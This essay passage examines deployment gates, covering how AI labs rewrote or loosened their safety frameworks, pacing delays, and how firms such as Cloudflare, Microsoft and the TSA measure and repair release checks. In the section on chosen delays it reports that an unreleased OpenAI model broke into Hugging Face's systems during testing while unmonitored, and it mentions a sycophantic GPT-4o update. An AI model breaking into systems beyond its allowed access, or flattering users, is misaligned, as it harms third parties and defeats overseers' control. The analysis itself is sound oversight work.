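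AI companies usually describe their safety tests in a model card or system card, a document that accompanies a release. TechCrunch reported in April 2025 that Google had published the card for Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks after making the model available. Google said it had already done the safety tests and had considered the first release "experimental". The same month, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it wasn't a frontier model.

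A late card means that people used the model for several weeks while outsiders had no way to check the tests, although the tests themselves may have been done on time. The labels also work much like the risk ratings at Rogers and Optus, because a company that calls a release "experimental" or "not frontier" can give it lighter treatment. In its framework, OpenAI promises to publish results for "major deployments", but the company decides which deployments are major. OpenAI didn't announce the April 2025 GPT-4o update in advance and published release notes with little detail because it expected the update's effects to be subtle.

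Evidence of a release without a required approval is much rarer. The New York Times reported in June 2024 that Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India in late 2022, before a joint Microsoft and OpenAI safety board had reviewed it. Microsoft first denied this, then confirmed it. The tests were small, but evidently nothing in the release process stopped them, so getting the board's approval depended on people remembering the rule. One confirmed case isn't enough to tell how common such releases are, because outsiders learn of them mainly when former employees talk.

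### Relaxing safeguards because a rival has

A company can avoid breaking its own rule by changing the rule first, which leaves critics no breach to point to. The wording of these policies therefore deserves as much attention as compliance with them.

OpenAI's April 2025 framework lets the company lower its safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that this clause drew criticism, and TechCrunch's *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) linked it to growing competitive pressure to release models quickly. The clause is narrower than the headlines suggest, because OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done and judge that its own change wouldn't meaningfully raise the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

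The reasoning behind the clause is sound up to a point. Suppose an attacker has an 80% chance of getting dangerous help from a rival's model and a 5% chance of getting it from OpenAI's, and that the two chances are independent. If OpenAI relaxes its safeguards and the chance of getting help from its model rises to 20%, the attacker's chance of getting help from at least one model rises from 81% to 84%. Without the rival's model, it would have risen from 5% to 20%, so the relaxation does far less harm when the rival's model is available.

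But three percentage points is still an increase, and OpenAI decides whether it is "meaningful". The requirement to stay ahead of the rival is also weak, because it ties the minimum to the least careful company. If one company's safeguards stop 60% of harmful requests, others that stop 95% could drop to 61% and still meet that condition. The clause also doesn't require OpenAI to restore its old safeguards when the rival improves. An expiry date would easily fix this, as with any other waiver.

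Anthropic's 2025 policy had a similar provision. The company might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent protection, because its own model would then add little risk. If it did so, it would acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. Google DeepMind, according to ConductAtlas, states that its security measures deliver their full benefit only if the rest of the industry adopts them. All three positions rest on the true observation that one careful company can't make the world safe alone. But each company could treat the others' behaviour as a reason to relax its own safeguards, so protection could weaken across the industry without any company first breaking a promise.

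### Thresholds that moved before a launch

OpenAI published its revised framework on 15 April 2025 and released its o3 model the next day. The revision removed persuasion from the abilities the framework tracks. In the earlier version, a model would have reached the Critical level if it could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests.

OpenAI said that persuasion didn't fit its definition of severe harm and that many of the risks needed a response from society as a whole. It kept other measures, such as a ban on using its products for political campaigning. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI policy, finds this argument unconvincing. He agrees that society has to respond too, but denies that this excuses the company from tracking its models' ability to persuade.

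There is little sign that OpenAI's old rule on persuasion would have stopped o3, though the timing of its removal looks bad. OpenAI had rated earlier models "medium" for persuasion, and its rules at the time allowed it to release medium-rated models. The old category probably wouldn't have caught the sycophantic GPT-4o update ten days later either, because it covered a model's ability to change people's minds, whereas the update made the model agree with users too readily. The stronger criticism is that OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion while models were getting better at it.

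The same revision lowered the priority of safety drills in favour of having testers continuously attack the company's own safeguards. Those attacks test whether a safeguard holds, but not whether staff know what to do when one fails, something Cloudflare had to relearn.

Anthropic made a narrower change on 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4 under its stricter "ASL-3" security standard for the first time. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that the standard no longer required protection against theft by employees who already had access to the systems that handle a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Defending against such employees is very hard, so the old requirement may have been unrealistic. But a company that has to meet a requirement in about a week has a strong incentive to conclude that it is unrealistic. Someone with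 no stake in the launch should have approved the change, and Anthropic should have explained it prominently.

### Anthropic's 2026 rewrite

Anthropic made the largest revision on 24 February 2026, when it replaced the central promise of its policy. The table shows this revision alongside OpenAI's change on persuasion and the rule OpenAI tightened after the GPT-4o update.

| Rule | Before | After |
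|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's main commitment | "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that keep risks acceptable | A "voluntary framework we use to mitigate catastrophic risks" |
| Persuasion at OpenAI | A tracked ability with its own Critical threshold | Outside the framework, under other company policies |
| Behavioural faults at OpenAI | Tests mostly tracked progress | Faults can block a launch |

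The old wording made Anthropic's policy a blocking gate, at least on paper, because it committed the company to stop if the safeguards weren't ready. Part of the idea in 2023 was that this promise would force people to build the safeguards in time, because the next model couldn't go ahead without them.

The February 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* opens with recommendations for the whole industry and has an appendix of commitments that relate to competitors. Time magazine reported that Anthropic would now delay development if its leaders believed both that the company was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Under that condition, the company would not have to delay if its leaders thought it was level with its rivals.

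Anthropic said the rewrite resulted from more than two years' experience with the policy's benefits and shortcomings and would make decisions more transparent. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that unilateral promises made little sense while competitors were "blazing ahead", implying that less careful companies would take the lead if Anthropic alone stopped.

The research organisation GovAI cautiously approved of the change. Its *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* argues that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow in practice. GovAI values the new roadmap and risk reports, though these still rely largely on Anthropic's own reporting. It also worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their commitments without adding anything in return.

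GovAI is right that a promise nobody would keep is a poor gate. Anthropic also changed its rule openly and gave reasons, which is better than keeping the rule and quietly making exceptions. The main loss is that outsiders can no longer easily tell when the company has broken its rule. Releasing a dangerous model without the safeguards would plainly have breached the old wording. Critics would now have to argue about who was leading the race and how large a risk counts as significant, and Anthropic's leaders make both judgements.

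Frequent revision adds to the problem. The policy went from version 3.0 to 3.4 in less than five months. Some of those changes may well have strengthened it, but it is hard for employees and outsiders to hold a company to a rule that may change from month to month.

### Delays that companies chose

OpenAI and Anthropic have also slowed down voluntarily. OpenAI did so after one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that monitoring wasn't running on that model because OpenAI had underestimated what it could do. Gates that match safeguards to measured ability generally have this weakness, because a model whose ability is underestimated gets weaker safeguards than it needs.

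By August 2026, early evidence also suggested that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the reward-based stage of training, on the company's latest models intended for release. OpenAI also put its largest planned run on hold. It now monitors all reinforcement learning that involves tools, such as running code, for models at or above the level of its Sol model. It estimates that this monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the monitored activity.

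Under the new monitoring, staff get an alert and have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This is the right burden of proof because the activity stops if doubt remains, whereas OpenAI launched the GPT-4o update despite doubts about it.

OpenAI's April 2025 framework had set a stricter rule, which required the company to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI expected to revise the framework before any model reached that level, but Astra seems to have reached it first. In August, some Astra training continued under the new controls while many other jobs remained paused. That may satisfy the rule if the new controls count as the required standard, but OpenAI was writing that standard while Astra was already in training. A company in that position will be tempted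 to define adequate safeguards as whatever it can build soon.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The delay didn't follow an incident. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the reason, which was that Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it then had, and needed time to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

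Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. The wait is meant to limit how fast AI can speed up its own development. Amodei described it as an experiment and a small first step. He wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which Anthropic isn't yet imposing on itself.

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a group that models AI progress, estimated how long these measures would delay dangerous capabilities. Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the pretraining delay would postpone them by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the forecasting model slightly underestimates the effect. The effect is small because the rest of Anthropic's research would continue.

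| Measure | Estimated median delay |
|---|---|
| Pretraining put off by six weeks | 2–3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research, 4 weeks until it can do nearly all white-collar work |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months for the same milestones |

Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. During the wait, researchers would carry on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's own model, so their result doesn't independently confirm Lifland's, and all these figures depend on highly uncertain assumptions about how fast AI can improve itself.

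Some critics consider the measures far too small. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares them to slowing a car from 90 to 85 km/h in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. Lifland calls the essay a step in the right direction but thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress and probably an international agreement. Amodei rejects a complete halt as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

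The delay barely slows AI progress, by an estimated two to three days, but that estimate doesn't measure whether the delay makes Anthropic's next model safer. Six weeks spent on protecting the weights could prevent a theft even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost as soon as they would have without it. As a release gate, the delay should therefore be judged by whether the model meets the higher standard in January, and by whether Anthropic waits longer if it doesn't. Outsiders could judge this much better if Anthropic published the standard beforehand.

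The 14-day rule is easier to check because it sets a specific number, but Anthropic still decides which models "advance the frontier" and which research is aimed at capabilities. Work on faster training software, for example, might count as either engineering or capabilities research. The company should settle such cases before a model is ready, when the answer doesn't yet delay anyone's project.

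Investors don't seem to have punished the company. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, citing Reuters, reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement. Many things move a share price, so one morning's trading is weak evidence, but it counts a little against the idea that any delay is commercially ruinous. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, fairly summarizes Anthropic's broader record as that of a company that only sometimes does the right thing when it goes against its own interests.

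### What a company can't waive

A company can waive or rewrite a deployment gate it set itself, but not one required by law. OpenAI already separates the two, with a *Frontier Governance Framework* for models that fall under the European Union's AI Act and a Preparedness Framework that it remains free to define and change.

The US government has influenced release dates since June 2026. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes an executive order that disclaims any licensing requirement and calls for voluntary government access to top models up to 30 days before release. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, and OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

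These powers can stop a release that a company has approved, but they don't make the company apply its own gate. If the government raises no objection, OpenAI's chief executive can still accept the remaining risk, and a company may even treat the lack of objection as a reason to do so. Access 30 days before release would also have come too late for the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during testing. Amodei's proposed law would partly address this, because it would let the government block dangerous training and internal use as well as commercial releases, under a defined procedure meant to prevent arbitrary decisions.

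## Measuring and repairing a weakened gate

A law can require a company to keep a deployment gate, but somebody still has to check that the gate stops faulty releases. Much of the evidence is already in the company's logs, but each measure an engineer can take from them may look good while the gate is failing.

### What the logs can show

The bypass share is the easiest measure to calculate, and it is most useful when a company splits it by route and by team. A company with an overall share of 4% could still have one team that sends 40% of its releases through the emergency path.

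The choice of denominator also matters when a company calculates its override rate. Cloudflare has AI reviewers that can block its engineers' merge requests, but a person who comments "break glass" forces an approval whatever the AI found. *Cloudflare — Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026), sysdesign-wiki's summary of the company's account, reports that the AI examined 48,095 merge requests in its first 30 days and that engineers used the override on 288 of them, or 0.6%. But an override matters only if the AI would have blocked the change, so the more useful denominator is the number of merge requests it objected to. If that number was 6,000, engineers overrode at most one objection in 20, but if it was 600, they may have overridden nearly half.

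The bypass share also leaves out changes that never enter the firm's records. The FCA found that most financial firms did not effectively track their suppliers' changes. Supplier incidents made up 18% of all incidents reported in 2019, and changes caused 22% of those supplier incidents. About one reported incident in 25 therefore came from a supplier's change that the firm's own gate could not have stopped.

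The most useful figure for waivers is the age of those still open. The average duration of closed waivers leaves out the worst cases, which are the waivers nobody closes. The company should count each waiver's age from the day it was first granted, because otherwise a renewal makes a two-year-old waiver look new. A list of open waivers will still omit informal decisions, such as TSB's choice to test only one data centre.

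Time spent per approval is good evidence only when it is very short. If a reviewer opens a 600-line change and approves it 40 seconds later, they almost certainly didn't read it. But if they approve it after an hour, they may have spent much of that hour on something else. Time spent also makes a poor target, because reviewers can meet a minimum by leaving the page open.

### Why a low rejection rate is ambiguous

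A gate may reject few changes because most are good or because it misses the faulty ones. Suppose two companies each reject ten of 1,000 changes, and all ten are faulty. If the first company had 11 faulty changes in total, its gate caught 91% of them and one reached users. If the second had 100, its gate caught 10% and 90 reached users.

To tell these cases apart, the company has to count the faults that turn up after release. If the gate stopped S faulty releases and missed E, its detection rate is S / (S + E). This figure is usually too high, because some missed faults are never found and some releases are rejected for missing paperwork rather than faults.

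The same reasoning applies to the change advisory boards that rejected nothing in 2019. Across the firms in the FCA's review, 3.8% of major changes caused an incident. If the firms with those boards were anywhere near average, some of the changes the boards approved were faulty. The boards may have rejected nothing because they couldn't detect the faults from the documents they received, or because teams had already withdrawn their worst changes.

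Comparing the failure rates of bypassed and gated changes can mislead about a gate's effect, because people choose which changes bypass it. In the FCA's data, major changes generally received more scrutiny but failed more than twice as often as changes overall. Firms examined these changes closely because they were complex, so the scrutiny probably didn't cause the failures.

A fairer test is to pick some expedited changes at random, put them through the full gate and count the faults it finds. Waiting for outages would take much longer. A company needs about 1,500 changes in each group to have an 80% chance of telling a failure rate of 1.5% from one of 3%. With 40 emergency changes a month, it would need more than three years to collect that many.

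### Planting known faults

A company can measure the detection rate much faster by planting faults. A tester takes a real change, adds a fault modelled on a past incident and submits it as ordinary work. The tester knows which changes are faulty, so nobody has to wait for an outage to find out what the reviewers missed. The release system must block these changes even if reviewers approve them, or the test itself could cause an outage.

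If reviewers catch 14 of 20 planted faults, the estimated detection rate is 70%, with a 95% interval of roughly 48% to 85%. This is the Wilson interval,

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where p is the share caught, n is the number planted and z is 1.96. With 140 of 200 caught, the interval narrows to about 63% to 76%. Twenty faults are therefore enough to expose a gate that stops almost nothing, but too few to show that a gate has slipped from 70% to 60%.

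Automated gates are easier to test, because a planted fault takes no reviewer's time. After its outages in October 2025, Microsoft added a process called Food Taster to every Azure Front Door server. Food Taster loads each new configuration before the processes that handle customer traffic do, so a bad configuration should crash only Food Taster. In a January 2026 drill, engineers gave Food Taster a deliberately faulty configuration. Tiwari and colleagues report that Food Taster crashed as expected, that the system halted the update within about five seconds, and that customer traffic was unaffected. The drill shows that the mechanism works, but measuring its detection rate would require testing it with many different faults.

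### What airports have learned from planted threats

Airports have far more experience with this method. Threat image projection adds pre-recorded X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs to the images of passengers' bags, and screeners learn at once whether they caught one. At many airports, European Union rules require screeners who catch too few to retrain and pass a test before they return to work. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) found that screeners at one European airport caught 88% of the projected threats. Earlier studies found rates of about 80% to 90%.

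Undercover tests in the United States gave much worse results. In 2015, Transportation Security Administration (TSA) staff failed 67 of 70 tests in which agents tried to carry mock weapons or explosives through checkpoints, according to ABC News figures in Security Magazine. They caught 4%, with an interval of about 1% to 12%, so bad luck can't explain the low rate. Fortune (2017) reported a failure rate of around 80% in later tests, again citing ABC News.

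Part of the gap comes from what each method tests. Projected images test only whether the person at the screen notices a threat, while undercover agents test the whole checkpoint, including the scanners, procedures and physical searches. In one of the 2015 tests, an agent set off the metal detector, and the screener who then searched him still missed a fake explosive taped to his back. The undercover testers also knew the TSA's procedures and often made the tests as difficult as they could, according to Good Morning America. A 4% catch rate in these tests therefore doesn't mean that 96% of ordinary smugglers would get through.

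Similarly, a software company that plants bugs only in code review could mistake a good score for proof that its whole release process works. It would learn more by also trying to release a harmless but forbidden change through the emergency path, under a mislabelled risk rating or in a settings file.

Planted threats can also be too easy to recognise. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 projected images, and 34% of the images had visible flaws or showed an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for images of loose items in a tray and 8% for images of bags. Screeners who learn to spot the fakes will score well without getting better at finding real weapons. A bug that looks out of place in an otherwise tidy change could inflate a code reviewer's score in the same way.

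It is less certain whether planting faults makes people more alert. In an experiment in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, 102 students looked for a letter T that appeared in 10% of displays. Adding 50 displays with known targets and feedback improved their detection in the ordinary displays, with no clear rise in false alarms. But when the students had to look for either a T or an O, the benefit depended on how often the planted displays contained the same letter. A company that always plants the same kind of bug may therefore train its reviewers to find mainly that kind.

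*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* gives a less favourable result from an experiment with simulated tumours. Planted targets led volunteers to find more of the real targets but also to raise more false alarms. Because the volunteers were no better at telling real targets from false alarms than under the usual system of two readers, planting faults is more dependable for measuring a gate than for repairing it.

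The measurement is useful only if somebody acts on it. *Aviation Security*, a 2019 report by the US Congress's auditor, the GAO, found that TSA inspectors had submitted nine weaknesses to a new repair process since 2015. By September 2018 the process had formally resolved none of them, and officials had sometimes taken up to seven months to decide which office should start. According to CBS News' *A security warning, buried*, the Department of Homeland Security later restricted a key finding from newer undercover tests to 13 people, none of them in the TSA's leadership. In March 2026, nearly five months after the final report, the TSA still hadn't told the auditors whether it agreed. A company that plants faults should send the results to the people who can repair the gate and set a deadline for their answer.

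### Waivers that expire automatically

The usual repair for old waivers is an expiry date that software enforces. After that date, the gate blocks the team's next release until the release passes the check or someone grants a new waiver. At five new waivers a week, a strict two-week limit would keep ten open at a time, instead of the 200 in the earlier example. The limit works only if each renewal requires a new decision.

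There is little published evidence on automatic expiry, and the most detailed case concerns a pause on updates, which is nearly the opposite of a waiver. Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026) describes a temporary restriction that had stopped operating system updates for a group of network gateways, the machines that connect customers' networks to Azure. When the restriction expired on 30 September 2026, many updates resumed within a short period. The restarting gateways all requested their configuration from the same regional services, which an earlier change had slowed, and the services could not keep up.

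A faulty health check made the outage worse. The system updates redundant gateways one at a time, so that one keeps working while its partner restarts. But it marked some gateways as healthy before they had recovered their configuration, then restarted their partners too. Some customers temporarily lost their connections. The trouble affected 33 regions and lasted from 20:30 UTC until 02:15 the next morning.

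Expiry was only one of several causes, but it is an easy one to avoid. Ending a temporary measure is a change, so it needs a staged rollout like any other. Microsoft planned to make paused updates resume in stages by the end of October 2026. A company can stagger the expiry dates of its waivers and warn each team a week or two ahead. If 200 waivers all expire on 31 December, the gate may block 200 releases at once, and a manager will be tempted to renew the whole list without reading it.

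### Making the safe route as fast as the bypass

Engineers have little reason to bypass a gate that takes only a few minutes. Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) reports that the median wait for a first review was often hours when engineers relied on colleagues. The AI reviewers take a median of 3 minutes 39 seconds. A human still reviews the code, but the engineer who wrote it can fix obvious faults while waiting.

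Part of that speed comes from matching the review to the size of the change. Up to seven specialised AI reviewers examine a large change, each looking for one kind of problem, such as security or performance. A change of ten lines or fewer normally gets one general reviewer and a coordinator that makes the decision. Size is a reasonable guide to risk on average, but a single firewall rule took down Cloudflare's network in 2019. The company partly allows for this by fully reviewing every change to a security-sensitive file.

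Staged rollouts can be frequent too. In one week of spring 2026, Cloudflare started more than 50 releases of Workers, its system for running customers' programs. Each release reached users in waves, beginning with customers on the free plan. Releases often overlapped, so a change could spend hours in a staged rollout without holding up the next one.

Engineers rarely override the AI reviewers, which may be because people tolerate a fast gate. But it could also be because these reviewers tend to approve changes. A single warning doesn't block an otherwise clean change, so engineers have fewer blocks to override.

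### Cloudflare's Codex

One of Cloudflare's specialised AI reviewers checks changes against the Codex, a set of engineering rules that became mandatory for all its teams in 2026. Experts propose a standard in a document that colleagues discuss, and the company turns each approved standard into short rules of the form "If you need X, use Y". A change that an AI reviewer thinks may break a rule needs an additional manual review, so people spend their limited time on the changes most likely to need it.

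One rule forbids the command ".unwrap()" outside tests and build scripts. In the programming language Rust, this command crashes a program if an expected value is missing, and it caused the outage of November 2025. Cloudflare believes that if the rules had been in force earlier, its reviewers would have rejected the faulty code that caused the November and December outages.

That is credible, but it is an easy test, because engineers wrote the rules with those outages in mind. The December error had also been in the code for years, so a reviewer that checks only new changes would have to have been in use when the error was introduced. An ordinary program that searches for forbidden commands could find every ".unwrap()" more reliably than an AI model. AI is more useful for broad rules, such as requiring services to check that the systems they depend on are in an expected state, because somebody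 has to judge what "expected" means.

Planted faults would be a better test of the Codex, especially faults that its authors hadn't seen. Running 200 reviews would cost roughly $200, at the median of 98 cents each. Cloudflare should also count how many warnings turn out to be false. Its first attempts at AI review produced many vague suggestions and invented errors, and the company now tells each reviewer what to ignore. If most of the extra manual reviews find nothing, people will start to approve those without reading them too.

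Cloudflare says the Codex applies to its entire codebase without exception, but an engineer can still force an approval by commenting "break glass". That is reasonable for an urgent repair or when the AI service is down. The company should then manually review the change after the release, because otherwise the comment exempts it from the rule permanently.

### Error budgets

Google uses a different repair, tightening the gate when users have encountered too many errors. A team first agrees on a reliability target, such as answering 99.9% of requests correctly. The remaining 0.1% is its error budget. For a service with a million requests in four weeks, that allows 1,000 errors. A complete outage would use up the budget in about 40 minutes.

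*Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) sets out release rules for an imaginary game service. Releases go ahead while the service meets its target. If the service has exceeded its error budget for the past four weeks, the team halts all changes until it is back within its target. This removes much of the argument about whether a release is safe enough, because the developers and reliability engineers agreed on the limit before anyone wanted to defend a particular release.

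The policy exempts security fixes and fixes for the highest-priority problems. The team may also keep working on new features if the cause was a company-wide network failure, or a service run by another team that has already frozen its own releases. If people disagree about the calculation or the response, the chief technology officer decides.

Hilton, Warner and Bramley (2018), in *Good housekeeping for error budgets*, give product managers a "silver bullet", a very limited right to release a critical feature during a freeze. They recommend treating each use as a failure and writing a postmortem about it. This is a sensible break-glass path for commercial deadlines, because the manager who wants the release bears some of the consequences.

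The exemption for high-priority fixes is easier to abuse, since a team can call almost anything a top priority. Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services* exempts bug fixes only if they are urgent and address a cause of the increased errors. A reviewer can check the error logs to see whether a fix addresses such a cause.

Such a freeze might have prevented Cloudflare's outage on 5 December 2025. With a 99.9% target, the three-hour outage on 18 November would have used up the error budget several times over, so the freeze would still have applied on 5 December. The firewall protection against the React flaw would have gone ahead as a security fix. The change that caused the December outage, switching off an internal test tool, should have been delayed, though engineers might have argued that it was part of the fix.

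An error budget reacts only to harm that has already happened. A team that bypasses its tests and gets lucky keeps its full budget and can go on releasing at full speed. The budget can also miss a rare disaster such as a theft of customers' data, which might cause no failed requests.

Hilton and colleagues expect unusually many failures in the week after a holiday freeze, because the changes developers prepared during it all reach users together. Azure's gateway updates caused a similar surge. Hilton and colleagues therefore want developers to spend a freeze on reliability instead of new features. They also suggest milder measures, such as raising the share of the team's time spent on reliability from 5% to 50% while the service misses its target.

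### How Azure Front Door slowed down and sped up again

A company that tightens a gate after an outage usually faces pressure to loosen it. Amazon set its stricter approvals to last 90 days, while Microsoft tied the end of its stricter gate at Azure Front Door to specific repairs.

Before October 2025, a customer's configuration change reached all of Azure Front Door's sites in about 5 to 10 minutes, which was normal for the industry. After the outage of 29 October, Microsoft blocked such changes for a week while it added safeguards. According to Tiwari and colleagues, it then added more rollout stages with longer waits between them, and planned to return closer to the old speed once further protections were ready.

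| Period | Time for a change to reach all sites |
|---|---|
| Before the October 2025 outages | 5–10 minutes |
| December 2025 | About 45 minutes |
| March 2026 | About 20 minutes |
| Planned for the end of April 2026 | About 15 minutes |
| Latest customer documentation | Up to 15 minutes |

The latest figure comes from the Azure China edition of Microsoft's *Azure Front Door frequently asked questions (FAQ)*, so it is slightly weaker evidence for the worldwide service, but it matches the April target. The rollout is therefore about three times as fast as in December 2025, but still slower than before the outages. Microsoft is working to reduce the rollout time further.

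Customers wanted the old speed back. In February 2026, one asked on a Microsoft forum whether to switch to CloudFront, Amazon's competing service, because clearing outdated copies of files took so long. Venkatesan S (2026), a moderator working for Microsoft, replied that clearing them still took 20 to 45 minutes and that there was no official date for a return to normal. He suggested giving each new version of a file a different name so that customers wouldn't need to clear the old one.

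A slow rollout also delays repairs. Azure Front Door processes one change at a time, so a customer who makes a mistake has to wait for the faulty change to finish rolling out before the correction can start. The mistake and the correction together take about 30 minutes at 15 minutes per change, and would have taken about an hour and a half at 45 minutes per change.

Microsoft's decision to speed up again looks justified. The company first put Food Taster in place and made servers finish processing a configuration before reporting success. It now expects to detect faults like the one of 29 October within 10 seconds at each stage, which makes long waits less valuable.

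But Food Taster handles no customer traffic, so it can't reveal faults that appear only when certain requests arrive. The waits between stages remain the main protection against such faults. Before cutting the time further, Microsoft should check how long past ones took to appear.

### Preventing faults or recovering from them

Some engineers would rather put this effort into small changes and fast recovery. A small change is easier to understand, and if it fails, people can quickly find the cause and undo the change. Fast recovery also helps with faults that no gate's designers could have anticipated. Tiwari and colleagues conclude from Azure Front Door's outages that prevention alone is not enough.

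Speeding up recovery can be a much better way to reduce harm than strengthening the gate. On 29 October 2025, Azure Front Door's servers took about 4.5 hours to rebuild their configuration. Microsoft has since cut this to about an hour, and planned to bring it below 10 minutes in April 2026. If the harm from an outage is proportional to its length, going from 4.5 hours to 10 minutes reduces the harm by a factor of 27. A gate that stops 90% of faulty releases would have to stop 99.6% to achieve the same reduction.

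The FCA's data also support small changes. Firms with smaller, more frequent releases had fewer failures than firms with long release cycles. This may partly reflect the age of the firms' systems, since firms with more old technology had more failures and were slower to adopt newer ways of working. People from the firms blamed the high failure rate of major changes partly on the difficulty of breaking them into pieces.

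Fast recovery helps much less when most of the harm can't be undone. Suppose an outage costs $100,000 an hour and lasts 4.5 hours, for a total of $450,000. Recovering in 10 minutes would cut that to about $17,000, a saving of 96%. If the same fault also exposes customers' data, at an immediate cost of $2 million, recovering in 10 minutes cuts the total only from $2.45 million to about $2.02 million, a saving of 18%. A gate that caught the fault before deployment would have avoided the whole loss.

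Restoring emergency calls after the Optus outage could not help the people who had died. A company may also be unable to complete a recovery itself. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty file after 78 minutes but could not restart its customers' computers. An AI company can return users to an earlier model within a day, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, but it can't take back dangerous instructions a model has already given someone or recover every copy of a model's weights after a theft.

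A company should decide how much checking a release needs partly by how much harm would remain if the release were perfectly reversed. A new colour on a shopping page would leave almost none, so a short staged rollout and a quick way to undo the change are enough. A blocking gate is worth a long delay for a change to emergency calls, a deletion of customer records or a model that could help someone build a weapon. A staged rollout protects less in those cases because the first small group of users may already suffer irreversible harm.
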